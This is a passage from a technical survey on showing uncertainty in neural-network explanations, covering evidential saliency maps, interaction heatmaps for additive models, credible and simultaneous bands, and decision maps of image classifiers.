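In one photograph of a cat, the network's belief was 0.35 for cat and 0.37 for dog, with a vacuity (the score for missing evidence) of 0.28. The conflict map was brightest on the face and upper body, where cats and dogs look alike. Another photograph showed a parachutist above the Statue of Liberty. The network had no class for statues, but this appeared mainly as conflict between parachute (0.47) and church (0.33). The vacuity was only 0.21, so a reader who relied on it would have underestimated how unfamiliar the image was. In a third example, a brain scan for Alzheimer's disease, the printed beliefs and vacuity add up to 1.22, although the method requires them to add up to 1.

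Readers could also misread the map of missing evidence. If a network has a belief of 0.9 in one class and a vacuity of 0.1, a background pixel that matters for no class still gets the maximum value of 1. The map is in effect a saliency map with its colours reversed, so a plain background will look like a serious gap in the network's knowledge.

This affects the main experiment, in which Jeong and colleagues removed pixels in order of their values and measured the change in the network's outputs. On handwritten digits, removing the pixels marked with the least missing evidence raised the vacuity much more than removing those with the most (0.54 against 0.13). But the pixels with the least missing evidence are the ones that support the classification, so this result mostly confirms that the saliency maps work. The difference was much smaller on CIFAR-10 (0.49 against 0.40) and on the brain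 scans (0.52 against 0.48). Only 5 digits and 33 scans showed any conflicting evidence, so the samples for testing it were small.

Jeong and colleagues acknowledge that their maps spread one assessment of the whole image over its pixels. A dog's face alone might justify a belief of 0.9 and its half-hidden body only 0.3, but the method never evaluates them separately. They propose dividing an image into 50 to 100 regions and running the network on each. This would measure local evidence directly but require 50 to 100 times as much computation.

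## Uncertainty about an interaction surface and ways to draw it

The data can determine a prediction precisely without determining the individual terms that add up to it. A map of predictive uncertainty may therefore show low uncertainty even though the heatmap for age and blood pressure could have a quite different shape. To judge an interaction surface, a reader needs the uncertainty of the surface itself and a way to see it on a plot that already uses colour for the interaction.

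### Two networks with identical predictions

Suppose an ensemble has two additive networks with pair terms, and the four combinations of age and blood pressure are equally common. Both networks add 1 to the log-odds of death for older patients with high blood pressure and nothing for anyone else. Network A does this entirely in its pair term. Network B's curves add 1 for older patients and 1 for patients with high pressure, and its pair term subtracts 1 for everyone except younger patients with normal pressure.

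| | Younger, normal | Younger, high | Older, normal | Older, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A, pair term | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Network B, sum of curves | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Network B, pair term | 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Total, either network | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Standard deviation of the raw pair terms | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Purified pair term, either network | 0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 | 0.25 |

The networks agree about every patient, so the epistemic variance of the prediction is zero everywhere. Their raw pair terms nevertheless differ by up to 2. For any sum of terms,

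$$\text{Var}(F) = \sum_t \text{Var}(f_t) + 2\sum_{s<t}\text{Cov}(f_s, f_t),$$

and in this ensemble the negative covariance between the curves and the pair term exactly cancels their variances.

Purifying each network gives two identical pair terms with no spread, because the networks had learned the same interaction and only stored it differently. Purifying the average of the raw pair terms (0, −0.5, −0.5 and 0) gives the same checkerboard, since the order of purifying and averaging does not affect the average surface. The order does affect the spread, and the raw spread cannot be corrected afterwards. For instance, purifying the table of variances (0, 0.25, 0.25 and 1) would leave −0.125 in two cells, and a variance cannot be negative. Each member therefore needs to be purified, with the same data weights, before the spread is computed.

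For unrestricted networks, the equivalent is to compute each member's interaction surface separately on the same cases. *The Quadrilateral Loss* (2026) proposes something similar for dense networks that a training penalty has made nearly additive. If an analyst has already trained several copies on resampled data, the spread of their effects serves as an uncertainty band without further training.

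Networks can still disagree after purification. In the earlier example of a cuff and an arterial line that always agree, a wide band around both curves is correct, because we cannot tell from the data which reading matters. Conversely, if two networks differ only in their constants, their predictions disagree but their interaction surfaces are the same.

### A Laplace approximation for each term

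*Improving Neural Additive Models with Bayesian Principles* (Bouchiat, Immer and colleagues, 2024) presents a neural additive model that gives every term its own credible band. Each feature's network has a Gaussian prior over its weights, with precision $\lambda_d$ (one divided by the prior variance). Training adjusts $\lambda_d$ along with the weights, by maximizing an estimate of the data's probability averaged over all possible weights. A large $\lambda_d$ pulls the feature's curve toward zero, so the model can discard features during training.

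The bands come from a linearised Laplace approximation, applied to each network separately:

$$\Sigma_d = \Big[\sum_n \gamma_n\, g_d(x_{nd})\, g_d(x_{nd})^\top + \lambda_d I\Big]^{-1}, \qquad \text{Var}[f_d(x_d)] = g_d(x_d)^\top\, \Sigma_d\; g_d(x_d).$$

Here $g_d$ is the gradient of the network's output with respect to its weights, and $\gamma_n$ measures how strongly case $n$ constrains the score. For a yes-or-no outcome, $\gamma_n$ is $p_n(1-p_n)$. The variance of the whole prediction is the sum of the variances of the terms, so a doctor can see which measurement makes a patient's risk uncertain.

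In experiments by Bouchiat and colleagues, ensembles of additive networks gave less reliable uncertainty bands. When the networks used ordinary units such as ReLU, the members tended to learn nearly the same curves, which made the band too narrow. The ExU units of Agarwal and colleagues partly restored the differences between members. The width of an ensemble's band therefore depends on the type of unit as well as the data.

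To choose pair terms, Bouchiat and colleagues first train the curves alone. They then give each curve a single multiplier, compute the posterior correlation between the multipliers of every two features, and score the pair by

$$I_{12} = -\tfrac12 \log\big(1 - \text{Corr}(\theta_1, \theta_2)^2\big).$$

A correlation of 0.5 gives a score of 0.14, and a correlation of 0.9 gives 0.83. Each of the ten highest-scoring pairs gets a two-input network, and training continues. The table shows results for predicting deaths from data recorded in the first 24 hours of intensive care. The patients come from two intensive-care databases, 14,960 from MIMIC-III and 27,347 from HiRID.

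| Model | MIMIC-III, AUC | HiRID, AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Neural additive model with ExU units | 0.776 | 0.896 |
| Laplace version, curves only | 0.796 | 0.901 |
| Laplace version, ten pairs | 0.802 | 0.901 |
| Additive boosted trees, curves only | 0.787 | 0.902 |
| Additive boosted trees, ten pairs | 0.797 | 0.905 |
| LightGBM (unrestricted boosted trees) | 0.806 | 0.907 |

On MIMIC-III, adding the ten pairs closed more than half of the gap between the Laplace curves and LightGBM. The improvement over the ordinary neural additive model is less impressive than it looks, because a neural additive model with ReLU units reached 0.790 without Bayesian treatment.

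On HiRID, adding ten pairs helped the additive boosted trees but not the Laplace version, which suggests that useful pairs existed and the Laplace version's ranking missed them. One possible reason is that the ranking score does not use the additive model's errors. For a numerical outcome, the posterior correlation depends on the outputs of the two curves and the noise level. The score can therefore be high for correlated features with purely additive effects and close to zero for independent features that interact strongly. Bouchiat and colleagues claim only that a high score can indicate a useful pair.

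For MIMIC-III, Bouchiat and colleagues plot the correlation matrix and two of the chosen surfaces, with the uncertainty of each. Mortality was higher for patients with many white blood cells and few platelets, and for patients with low oxygen saturation whose blood was slow to clot. The first combination is typical of a known risk factor for critically ill patients. They found no earlier research on the second and say it would need follow-up studies. The method centres its terms but doesn't purify them, so a high-risk corner on these surfaces may partly reflect main effects.

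### Treating the terms as independent

Giving each network its own $\Sigma_d$ sets the covariance between terms to zero. Bouchiat and colleagues do this deliberately, and explain why with an example of two unknown numbers, each with a prior of mean 0 and variance 100. A noisy measurement with variance 1 shows that their sum is about 20. The measurement constrains the sum tightly but each number only loosely, since one can rise if the other falls.

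| | Standard deviation of each number | Standard deviation of the sum |
|---|---|---|
| Joint posterior | 7.1 | 1.0 |
| Each number's posterior with the other fixed | 1.0 | 1.4 |

Treating the numbers as independent makes each one look seven times as certain as it is, and makes the sum look less certain than it is. Bouchiat and colleagues prefer the narrower bands because a curve's band should reflect uncertainty about its shape. One curve can shift up and another down by the same amount without changing any prediction, and these shifts would otherwise dominate the bands. However, centring every posterior draw before computing the variance would also remove the shifts, as purifying every ensemble member does, and would keep the remaining covariances.

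Those covariances matter when shapes, as well as constants, can move between two terms. For example, a U-shaped effect of age can move between the age curve and the age–pressure heatmap, and neither band would reflect this if each term's uncertainty were modeled separately.

The MIMIC-III model shows the same problem with correlated features. The anion gap is a blood measure equal to sodium minus the sum of chloride and bicarbonate. A high anion gap and low bicarbonate are both signs of excess acid in the blood. The model assigned the risk to the anion gap and flattened the curve for bicarbonate. When Bouchiat and colleagues retrained the model without the anion gap, the risk reappeared at low bicarbonate. The large $\lambda_d$ that flattens a curve also narrows its band, so a reader of the original plot could wrongly conclude that bicarbonate almost certainly doesn't matter.

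### Checking the bands against known surfaces

*Distributed Lag Neural Additive Models* (Helmersson, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) directly tested uncertainty estimates for two-input surfaces. Its networks estimate how an exposure, such as a hot day, affects an outcome over the following days. One axis of each surface is temperature, and the other is the lag, the number of days since the exposure. The uncertainty estimates combine a Laplace approximation for the last layer of each network with the variance between members of an ensemble.

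They simulated 200 datasets from each of four known surfaces and counted how often the 95% intervals contained the truth. None of the five methods they compared reached 95% coverage in every case. For the total effect over all lags, their method came closest to 95% in 11 of 12 comparisons. Adding the variance between ensemble members raised the coverage for all four surfaces, so the Laplace approximation alone had missed a relevant part of the uncertainty. A last-layer approximation treats what the earlier layers have learned as fixed.

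Coverage alone is a poor way to choose a method, because widening the intervals can raise it. On the full surfaces, every method with higher coverage than the paper's method also had wider intervals.

The uncertainty map of a surface also depends on its reference point. Helmersson and colleagues measure every effect relative to a chosen temperature. The effect at that temperature is therefore zero at all lags, and its uncertainty band has zero width even if few days had that temperature. A functional ANOVA surface, which averages zero over the data, would have a different uncertainty map for the same network.

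### Whether a pair interacts at all

Before studying a surface closely, a reader may want to know whether the two features interact anywhere. Cui, Marttinen and Kaski (2019), in *Learning Global Pairwise Interactions with Bayesian Neural Networks*, give each pair one score with a credible interval. They train a Bayesian network by dropout, with a separate linear part for main effects, and calculate the mixed second derivative at every case. They then divide the cases into $M$ clusters of similar cases. The Bayesian Group Expected Hessian is

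$$\text{GEH}_{12} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{n}\,\left|\,\frac{1}{n_m}\sum_{i \in m}\frac{\partial^2 F}{\partial x_1\,\partial x_2}(x_i)\right|,$$

where $n_m$ is the number of cases in cluster $m$. Each dropout draw gives a slightly different score. Cui and colleagues report an interaction when the mean score is more than two standard deviations above zero.

The number of clusters, $M$, determines the balance between false positives and missed interactions. Suppose the derivative is 1 for half the cases and −1 for the other half. With a single cluster, the derivatives average to zero, so the score is zero despite the interaction. With two well-chosen clusters, the score is 1. If every case is its own cluster, nothing cancels, so small errors in the network's derivatives add up to a positive score even for features that don't interact. Cui and colleagues increase $M$ until the ranking of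 the pairs stops changing much.

Averaging within clusters also makes the score less sensitive to small wiggles in the network's output. If the cases in a cluster filled a rectangle evenly, the average derivative would equal the four-corner difference divided by the rectangle's area. Small errors in the network's predictions would then cause only a small error in the score. Cui and colleagues prove a general result of this kind.

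To measure false positives, they shuffled the outcomes in three datasets 500 times, which destroys any real interaction. The table shows the share of pairs that still appeared to interact. A test at the 95% level should give about 0.05.

| Data | One cluster | Chosen number of clusters | Every case separate |
|---|---|---|---|
| California house prices | 0.015 | 0.097 (10 clusters) | 1.000 |
| Bicycle rentals | 0.017 | 0.042 (9 clusters) | 0.210 |
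| Energy use of buildings | 0.013 | 0.051 (15 clusters) | 0.089 |

The chosen numbers of clusters worked well on two datasets but gave about twice the intended false positive rate on house prices. The test has no guaranteed false positive rate because the score is an average of absolute values, which is above zero even without an interaction. The interval includes zero only if the score varies enough between draws, and averaging over more clusters tends to reduce that variation.

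Using a single cluster produced few false positives but missed the interaction between hour and working day in the bicycle data. In simulations with seven true interactions among eight features, it missed two whose positive and negative regions cancelled. Eleven clusters gave the best balance between false positives and missed interactions in those simulations. On the buildings data, two other methods ranked artificially added interactions better, probably because about 600 cases were too few for the network to learn from.

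Ranking interactions by score alone can put a less certain one first. On house prices, the pair with the highest score was total rooms and population, at 1.53, but its interval ran from 0.03 to 3.03. Longitude and latitude scored 0.90, with a narrower interval, from 0.24 to 1.56.

The method can also score pairs of hidden units. Cui and colleagues trained a network to recognize an image of a 7 followed by a 0. The strongest interaction was between a unit that responded to a 7 on the left and one that responded to a 0 on the right. In both uses, the method gives each pair a single number, which doesn't show where the interaction occurs or its direction.

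### Evidential and distributional additive models

Distributional neural additive models predict more than the average outcome. A typical version predicts a mean and a variance, each as a sum of curves, so one can plot how the noise in the outcome changes with age. The plot covers aleatoric uncertainty only. EviNAM, from Schleibaum, Teusch and colleagues (2026), in *EVINAM*, adds epistemic uncertainty by evidential learning. One of its outputs, $\nu$, acts as an amount of evidence, and the epistemic uncertainty is $1/\sqrt{\nu}$. Apart from a constant, $\nu$ is a sum of positive contributions from the features:

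$$\nu(x) = \nu_0 + \sum_j \nu_j(x_j).$$

In the experiments, both kinds of model used one feature per curve. Schleibaum and colleagues mention pair terms only as a possible extension.

Without pair terms, these models cannot identify unfamiliar combinations of familiar values. A 20-year-old with a systolic pressure of 190 is rare, but if the age and the pressure each contribute 8 units of evidence and the constant is negligible, $\nu$ is 16 and the epistemic uncertainty is 0.25, the same as for a common combination. The curves-only model of Bouchiat and colleagues has the same limitation because it adds up a variance for each feature. With either kind of model, an empty corner of a heatmap will look well supported.

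Schleibaum and colleagues ranked four models on 24 regression datasets by a score for the whole predicted distribution, with 1 as the best rank. The distributional model had an average rank of 1.29, EviNAM 1.92, an ordinary neural additive model 2.88 and an ensemble of them 3.92. EviNAM took about a third as long to train as the ensemble. It did worse on classification, recognizing letters with 48% accuracy, compared with 85% for the distributional model and 88% for the ensemble. On five regression datasets, an unrestricted evidential network had an average error of 0.23, compared with 0.49 for EviNAM, so leaving out interactions increased the error there.

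The plots for California house prices also raise doubts about whether the model separates the two kinds of uncertainty. Schleibaum and colleagues report that aleatoric uncertainty was higher where there were fewer observations. A shortage of data should raise epistemic uncertainty instead, though the pattern could be a coincidence. They acknowledge the criticisms of evidential learning described earlier, but argue that the estimates are still useful when a person can take over uncertain cases.

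### Adding uncertainty to a heatmap

A line plot can show uncertainty as a band around the curve, but a heatmap already uses both axes for the features and colour for the interaction, which leaves no obvious place for uncertainty. Steinparz and colleagues left open the problem of how to show variation between networks on such plots. Mapmakers have dealt with a similar problem for decades. In the 1970s, the US Census Bureau was already printing maps with two-variable colour schemes.

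The simplest solution is to draw two panels with the same axes, one for the average interaction and one for its standard deviation. Readers can look up both numbers exactly, but they have to match positions between the panels by eye. They can easily notice a strong colour in the first panel without checking the same spot in the second.

Contour lines of the standard deviation avoid that problem because they lie on top of the heatmap. One especially useful contour marks where the size of the interaction equals two standard deviations, separating the cells whose 95% band excludes zero from the rest. Contours work well only when the uncertainty changes smoothly, since otherwise the lines tangle.

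A plot can also fade the colours as the uncertainty rises, or mask the cells where it exceeds a threshold. Interaction heatmaps usually run from one colour through white to another, with white for zero. Fading to white would therefore make an unknown interaction look like a confirmed zero, so grey or hatching is safer. A mask also depends on the choice of threshold, and readers may mistake the mask's edge for a boundary in the data.

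*Reframing Spatial Uncertainty Visualisation with a Layered Grammar of Graphics* (2026) stresses that the designer has to balance the visual emphasis on the value and on its uncertainty to suit the purpose of the plot. *A Data- and Task- Oriented Design Framework for Bivariate Communication of Uncertainty* (2021) summarizes experiments by Retchless and Brewer in which people completed ranking tasks with maps. When colour represented both the value and its uncertainty, people interpreted the uncertainty better if it was shown in a few distinct steps of lightness.

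Value-suppressing palettes use fewer colours for the value as uncertainty rises. A palette might have eight colours for the most certain cells, then four, then two, and a single grey for the least certain. Two uncertain cells with different averages can then look the same, so a reader cannot compare them. *Value-Suppressing Uncertainty Palettes*, by Correll, Moritz and Heer, introduced these palettes and reported an online experiment in which people gave more weight to uncertainty in their decisions when using them than when using ordinary two-variable maps.

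The remaining methods show draws from the posterior, or members of the ensemble, instead of a summary. A pixel map divides each cell into small squares and colours each square by one draw, so an uncertain cell looks speckled. A transparency map overlays the draws, which blends their colours. An animation shows one complete surface after another.

Complete draws of an interaction surface, unlike the other displays, show how the errors in neighbouring cells vary together. These errors are usually correlated, which a standard deviation for each cell does not show. Two ensembles can have the same average and standard deviation in every cell, even if the whole saddle grows and shrinks in one and each cell varies independently in the other. An animation of the draws would make the difference obvious, and a page of about nine small heatmaps, one per draw, does much the same in print.

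### What readers see

In *Colour Blinded by the Noise*, Mason, Rogers and colleagues (2026) tested whether uncertainty makes an unreliable pattern harder to see. They adapted the test for colour blindness in which coloured dots form a digit. Each image had about 1,000 dots, about 20% of which formed the digit. They varied the difference in average value between the digit and the background, and the standard deviation of each dot's value. As the standard deviation rises, the evidence for a difference weakens, so a good display should make the digit fade.

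In the study, 137 people each viewed 125 images in five designs. The table shows how a one-unit increase in the standard deviation changed the odds of reading the digit correctly.

| Display | Change in log-odds | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Average only | 0.18 (not significant) | 1.20 |
| Average as hue, uncertainty as saturation | −0.04 (not significant) | 0.96 |
| Value-suppressing palette | −2.49 | 0.08 |
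| Pixel map, 50 draws | −0.70 | 0.50 |
| Transparency map, 50 draws | −0.60 | 0.55 |

Showing uncertainty as saturation hid an unreliable digit no better than not showing uncertainty at all, evidently because people could still see the pattern in the hues. With the pixel and transparency maps, the odds of reading the digit roughly halved with each step up in uncertainty. This decline had about the same shape as the decline in power of standard statistical tests, but the digit was too visible at high uncertainty and not visible enough at low uncertainty.

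The value-suppressing palette had the largest effect, but mainly because it drew every image at the highest standard deviation in a single colour, which hid even a digit that the statistical tests would easily have detected. The result therefore depends on where the designer places the palette's steps. *The Noisy Work of Uncertainty Visualisation Research* (2024) shows this with two maps of the same data, where a trend is visible on only one of the two colour scales. Anyone using such a palette for several interaction surfaces should use the same scale for all of them.

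Mason and colleagues tested whether people notice a pattern at all, while Correll and colleagues tested how people weigh uncertainty when making decisions, so their findings do not contradict each other. Mason and colleagues also kept the uncertainty the same for every dot in an image. On a real interaction surface, uncertainty is usually low in some regions and high in others, and a faded region beside a vivid one may make readers cautious in a way that an evenly faded image cannot.

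The experiment left out paired panels, contours and animations. Until someone tests them on interaction surfaces, it is reasonable to use a pair of panels for looking up numbers and several complete draws for judging whether the shape is real. The transparency map is weaker for looking up numbers because its blended colours may not appear in the legend.

### Pointwise and simultaneous bands

A pointwise 95% band contains the true value at any one chosen point with 95% probability, but the probability that it contains the whole curve or surface is usually lower. If a heatmap has 2,500 cells and its bands are correct, the true value will lie outside the band in 125 cells on average. With 20 independent cells, the chance that all the true values lie inside their bands is $0.95^{20}$, or about 36%.

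A simultaneous band contains the entire surface with the stated probability. One way to compute it from posterior draws is to find, for each draw $s$, the largest deviation from the average surface in units of standard deviation:

$$T_s = \max_{\text{cells}} \frac{|f_s(\text{cell}) - \bar f(\text{cell})|}{\text{sd}(\text{cell})}.$$

The band is $\bar f \pm c\,\text{sd}$ in every cell, where $c$ is the 95th percentile of the $T_s$. For normally distributed values, a pointwise band uses 1.96 standard deviations, while $c$ is about 3.0 with 20 independent cells and about 4.3 with 2,500.

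The cells of a real surface are not independent, so $c$ is usually smaller. An extreme example is a purified interaction between two features that each have two equally common values. One number determines all four cells, so the pointwise band is also simultaneous. The calculation needs many draws, because an ensemble of ten networks is too small to estimate the most extreme 5% of cases.

A pointwise band is enough for a doctor who looks up one patient's age and pressure, but someone who scans the heatmap for any region with an interaction needs a simultaneous band, because scanning amounts to testing every cell separately. Helmersson and colleagues state that their intervals are pointwise, so the intervals do not support statements about the shape of a whole surface.

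### Errors from the choice of model

Both kinds of band assume that the type of model is right. Suppose the true log-odds follow the pattern of networks A and B, and someone fits a model with only an age curve and a pressure curve by minimizing squared error. With unlimited data, the fitted value for older patients with high pressure is 0.25 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.75, but the true value is 1. More data narrows the band around 0.75 until it excludes the true value. The model also shows no uncertainty about the interaction, because its form sets the interaction to exactly zero. The same applies to every pair that an additive network with selected pairs leaves out.

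The simulations of Helmersson and colleagues show this kind of error in models that do have a surface. On the three more complicated surfaces, the other methods' errors grew mainly because the methods could not represent the true shape. The members of an ensemble of such models would share this error, so the spread between them would not reveal it.

Helmersson and colleagues also applied five methods to 4,638 days of temperature and mortality data from Chicago. In all five fits, both heat and cold raised mortality, but the temperature of lowest risk differed by several degrees. For extremely cold days, which were rare, the neural model had the narrowest intervals of the comparable models. Those intervals do not necessarily mean it was accurate, because in the simulations the neural surfaces tended to flatten where data were scarce, which understates any real effect there.

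Plotting the surfaces from several types of model side by side shows at least some of this uncertainty. The differences among the Chicago curves give a reader useful information about the safest temperature that is missing from each curve's own band. The comparison is informative only if the models differ in ways that affect the estimated interaction. For example, five models without pair terms would all give an interaction of zero.

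## Two-dimensional maps of models with many inputs

Two pixels make poor axes for a heatmap because changing one or two pixels of a photograph rarely changes what it shows. People who study image classifiers therefore draw maps on which all the pixels change from one point to the next. The simplest maps are flat slices through the space of possible images, while others use a curved surface that passes near many images.

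### A plane through three images

Three images define a plane, just as three points in a room do. If $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ are their lists of pixel values, every point on the plane has the form

$$x = x_1 + a(x_2 - x_1) + b(x_3 - x_1).$$

The three images are at $(a,b) = (0,0)$, $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$. The point with $a = b = 1/3$ is an equal blend of all three. To draw the map, one runs the classifier at each point of a grid and colours the point by the predicted class.

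Somepalli, Fowl and colleagues (2022), in *Can Neural Nets Learn the Same Model Twice?*, used such planes to test whether a network retrained from different random weights learns the same regions. They drew the planes through real images because predictions vary little elsewhere. On planes through images of random pixels, one network predicted "bird" almost everywhere. They also proved that a network whose output varies slowly enough gives nearly the same output for almost all random images. The output must vary more slowly as the number of pixels grows, so real networks may not meet this condition, and the plots are more direct evidence than the proof.

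One study compared two networks on 500 planes, each passing through three CIFAR-10 training images. It evaluated both networks at 2,500 points on each plane and calculated how often the predicted classes matched.

| Network | Agreement between training runs | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 (convolutional) | 83.7% | 95.3% |
| VGG-19 (convolutional) | 80.9% | 93.1% |
| Vision transformer | 75.1% | 75.5% |
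| MLP-Mixer | 66.5% | 82.0% |

Convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters all over an image, had similar regions on these maps, while the regions of other designs differed from theirs and from each other. Retraining changes the maps more than it changes predictions for real photographs. Two ResNet-18 networks that are each right on 95.3% of test images must agree on at least 90.6% of them. On the planes, where most points are blends of images that no camera would produce, the two networks agreed at only 83.7% of points.

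The planes also helped explain the known peak in test error at intermediate network widths. Somepalli and colleagues gave 20% of the training images wrong labels and varied the width of a ResNet-18. The test error peaked at a width of 10, where the network was just large enough to fit most of the labels. At that width, the planes broke up into many small regions that changed from run to run. At the standard width of 64, the regions were large and smooth again, although the network had fitted the wrong labels too. The areas around mislabelled images grew with width while the test error fell, so the peak came mainly from the unstable fragments. Somepalli and colleagues confirmed the pattern by counting regions on 1,000 planes, since a single plane could be unrepresentative.

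### Exact slices of ReLU networks

A grid can miss any region narrower than its spacing. *SplineCam* (Humayun, Balestriero and colleagues, 2023) avoids this for networks built from ReLU and similar units, which are linear within each of many regions. The method starts with a polygon on the chosen plane. Each first-layer unit switches on or off along a straight line, and these lines cut the polygon into cells. Within one cell the first layer is linear, so each second-layer unit also switches along a straight line, and these lines cut the cell further. After the last layer, the decision boundary in each cell is the straight line where two classes have equal scores.

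For example, the score $\text{ReLU}(x) + \text{ReLU}(y) - 1$ has its boundary where it equals zero. The two units divide the plane into four quadrants. Where both inputs are positive, the score is $x + y - 1$ and the boundary is a diagonal from (1, 0) to (0, 1). Where only $x$ is positive, the boundary is the line $x = 1$, and where only $y$ is positive, it is $y = 1$. Where neither is positive, the score is −1, so there is no boundary. Together, these pieces form one line with two bends, and finding it requires no sampling.

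Finding 1,000 regions in VGG16, a network with 138 million weights, took about seven minutes. For the VGG experiments, Humayun and colleagues replaced a max-pooling layer with average pooling, so those pictures are exact for the modified network. On the same slice of the MNIST handwritten digits, a convolutional network had 8,814 linear regions and a fully connected one had 318, although the convolutional network had fewer weights. The number and size of regions varied little with the slice's orientation. One slice may therefore be enough to estimate such statistics, as Humayun and colleagues suggest, but that doesn't mean it is enough to show where the boundary runs.

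The method gives the boundary exactly, so one can also look at the images on it. Images on the boundary between tops and trousers in Fashion-MNIST were ambiguous, as they should be. Some images on the boundary between 2 and 3 in MNIST were clearly threes, which suggests that the network had put the boundary in the wrong place.

### Slices toward the nearest boundary

On a plane through three photographs, an image can appear in the middle of a large region and still be very close to a boundary in a direction outside the plane. If the boundary near a CIFAR-10 image is flat, the closest boundary point on a randomly oriented plane through the image is typically about $\sqrt{3072/2}$, or 39, times as far away as the closest one in the full space of 3,072 inputs. A plane through three photographs isn't random, but it is not chosen to point toward the nearest boundary.

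In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) chose the directions for that purpose. For each of 100 correctly classified CIFAR-10 test images, they looked for the smallest change that alters the predicted class, then for the smallest such change at right angles to the first, and so on until they had 50 directions. Any two of these directions define a slice in which distances match those in the input space. They also measured the distance to the decision boundary along random directions between these 50.

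The boundary stayed close throughout these 50-dimensional spaces, and its distance grew slowly and smoothly with each added direction. In an ordinarily trained network, even the changes along the fiftieth direction were too small to notice by eye. This is evidence that such weak spots are not rare, isolated points. Adversarial training, in which a network learns from images altered to cause mistakes, moved the boundary farther away and made it flatter. It mattered more than the network's design or accuracy.

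The distances between the axes may be somewhat too small because Paiton and colleagues left out directions in which the boundary point would have had impossible pixel values. In some cases this removed more than half of the sampled directions for the ordinary network, probably those with the more distant boundaries.

### How a decision map works

A flat slice passes through only a few images. A decision map tries to put a whole dataset on one page, together with the classifier's behaviour between the data points. Wang, Machado and Telea (2023), in *Quantitative and Qualitative Comparison of Decision-Map Techniques for Explaining Classification Models*, describe the usual steps:

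1. Train the classifier.
2. Project the data to two dimensions, so that each image becomes a dot. Methods such as UMAP and t-SNE try to keep similar images close together.
3. Learn an inverse projection, a function that takes any position on the page and returns a full list of inputs. It learns from the known pairs of dots and images.
4. Lay a grid over the page and reconstruct an input for every pixel of the map, including pixels where no dot falls.
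5. Run the classifier on each reconstructed input, then colour the pixel by the predicted class. Brightness usually shows the classifier's confidence, meaning its predicted probability for that class.

The three best-known methods differ in the second and third steps. SDBM uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input to a few numbers and then reconstructs it.

| | DBM | SDBM | DeepView |
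|---|---|---|---|
| Projection | Any method, often UMAP | First half of an autoencoder that also learns classes | UMAP, with distances that also depend on the classifier's outputs |
| Inverse projection | A separate neural network | Second half of the autoencoder | UMAP with inputs and outputs swapped |
| Positions of the dots | Same for every classifier | Same for every classifier | Different for each classifier |
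| Typical regions | Irregular, with some islands | Smooth and star-shaped | Blobs with sudden breaks |

The same typical regions appear across datasets and classifiers, so a star-shaped region on an SDBM map reflects the autoencoder more than the classifier. The islands on DBM maps often contain no data, and Wang, Machado and Telea could not tell from the map whether the islands existed in the input space.

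The comparison used four real datasets and four kinds of classifier. One measure was the share of data points whose predicted class stays the same after projection and reconstruction. No method was best overall. DBM did best on handwritten digits but failed on news articles with 5,000 features, where DeepView did best. SDBM trained in under ten seconds on average, while DeepView took over 2.7 hours in the slowest test and could not draw maps larger than 150 by 150 pixels.

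Distances on the maps were unreliable for all three. Pixels equally close to a dot could represent inputs at very different distances from the data. In DBM's map of smartphone sensor readings, one entire region showed reconstructed inputs that were far from any real reading. To reveal such problems, Wang, Machado and Telea draw a second map showing how far each pixel's input is from the nearest training example in the full input space.

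### A sheet in input space

Even a perfect reconstruction at every pixel would leave most of the input space off the map. Wang and Telea (2024), in *Fundamental Limitations of Inverse Projections and Decision Maps*, demonstrated this first in three dimensions, where the whole input space can be drawn. They trained six classifiers on three measurements of 100 iris flowers from two species. To find each classifier's true decision regions, they evaluated it at every point of a 150 × 150 × 150 grid, about 3.4 million points. Then they drew the inputs reconstructed from each decision map's pixels in the same space.

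The inputs formed a thin sheet passing through or near the flowers. The sheet crossed the true boundary at roughly a right angle, and the line on the decision map showed only where they crossed. A flat sheet across the grid would pass through about 22,500 of the grid's points, or 0.7%, and each additional input would make that share 150 times smaller.

The maps still showed whether a classifier's boundaries in three dimensions were smooth or jagged. But the decision tree had two disconnected regions for one species, and only DBM's map showed them as separate. The other two methods' sheets crossed the same space differently. DBM and SDBM made smooth sheets that missed some of the flowers, so their maps showed more of how a classifier extrapolates. DeepView made a crumpled sheet that connected the flowers, so its map mostly showed the classifier's behaviour between them.

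Nobody can look at the sheet directly when there are more than three inputs, so Wang and Telea measured its dimension. For a 500 by 500 map, they grouped each reconstructed input with its 120 nearest neighbours among the others and counted the perpendicular directions needed to account for 95% of the group's variation, which is two for a flat sheet. They also measured the real data and the same data after projection and reconstruction in this way.

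| Data | Inputs | Original data | After DBM | After SDBM | After DeepView |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial clusters | 10 | 9.7 | 2.4 | 2.1 | 3.7 |
| Artificial clusters | 100 | 66.1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 3.7 |
| Smartphone sensors | 561 | 54.0 | 2.9 | 2.0 | 6.9 |
| MNIST digits | 784 | 53.3 | 3.9 | 2.0 | 6.0 |

The measurement is rough. It gives 66 for clusters that vary in 100 directions, and 53 for digits, for which earlier estimates ranged from 13 to 33. But every estimate for the real data is far above two. The result for the pixels of the maps themselves was 2 almost everywhere for DBM and SDBM, and averaged 2.2 for DeepView. DeepView's values reached 9 near some data points, but when Wang and Telea enlarged areas with high values, the values there fell to about 2. A folded two-dimensional surface can seem to have more dimensions when it is measured too coarsely.

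This finding matters because a decision map fills the page without gaps, and nothing on it shows readers that a different surface would give a different map of the same classifier. One could object that the finding was obvious, since a smooth function of two coordinates can only produce a surface. That is mostly true of smooth functions, but Wang and Telea reply that some continuous curves and surfaces fill higher-dimensional spaces, and that nobody knew how close to flat the surfaces produced by these complicated networks were.

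### Moving the sheet

One sheet cannot cover the input space, so one response is to let the reader move the sheet. *LCIP* (Wang, Dennig and colleagues, 2026) does this by adding a code of 16 numbers, $z$, to the two map coordinates. One network computes $z$ from an input, and another reconstructs the input from its map position and $z$. A third network is trained to predict the position from $z$ alone, and training penalizes codes that make this prediction accurate. The code therefore comes to hold the information that the projection lost. For handwritten digits, the position mostly determined which digit appeared, and the code determined the style of writing.

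At a map position $p$ without data, the method interpolates a code $z_p$ from nearby examples. The user then picks a source position $p_s$ and a target example with code $z_t$, and moves a slider $\alpha$:

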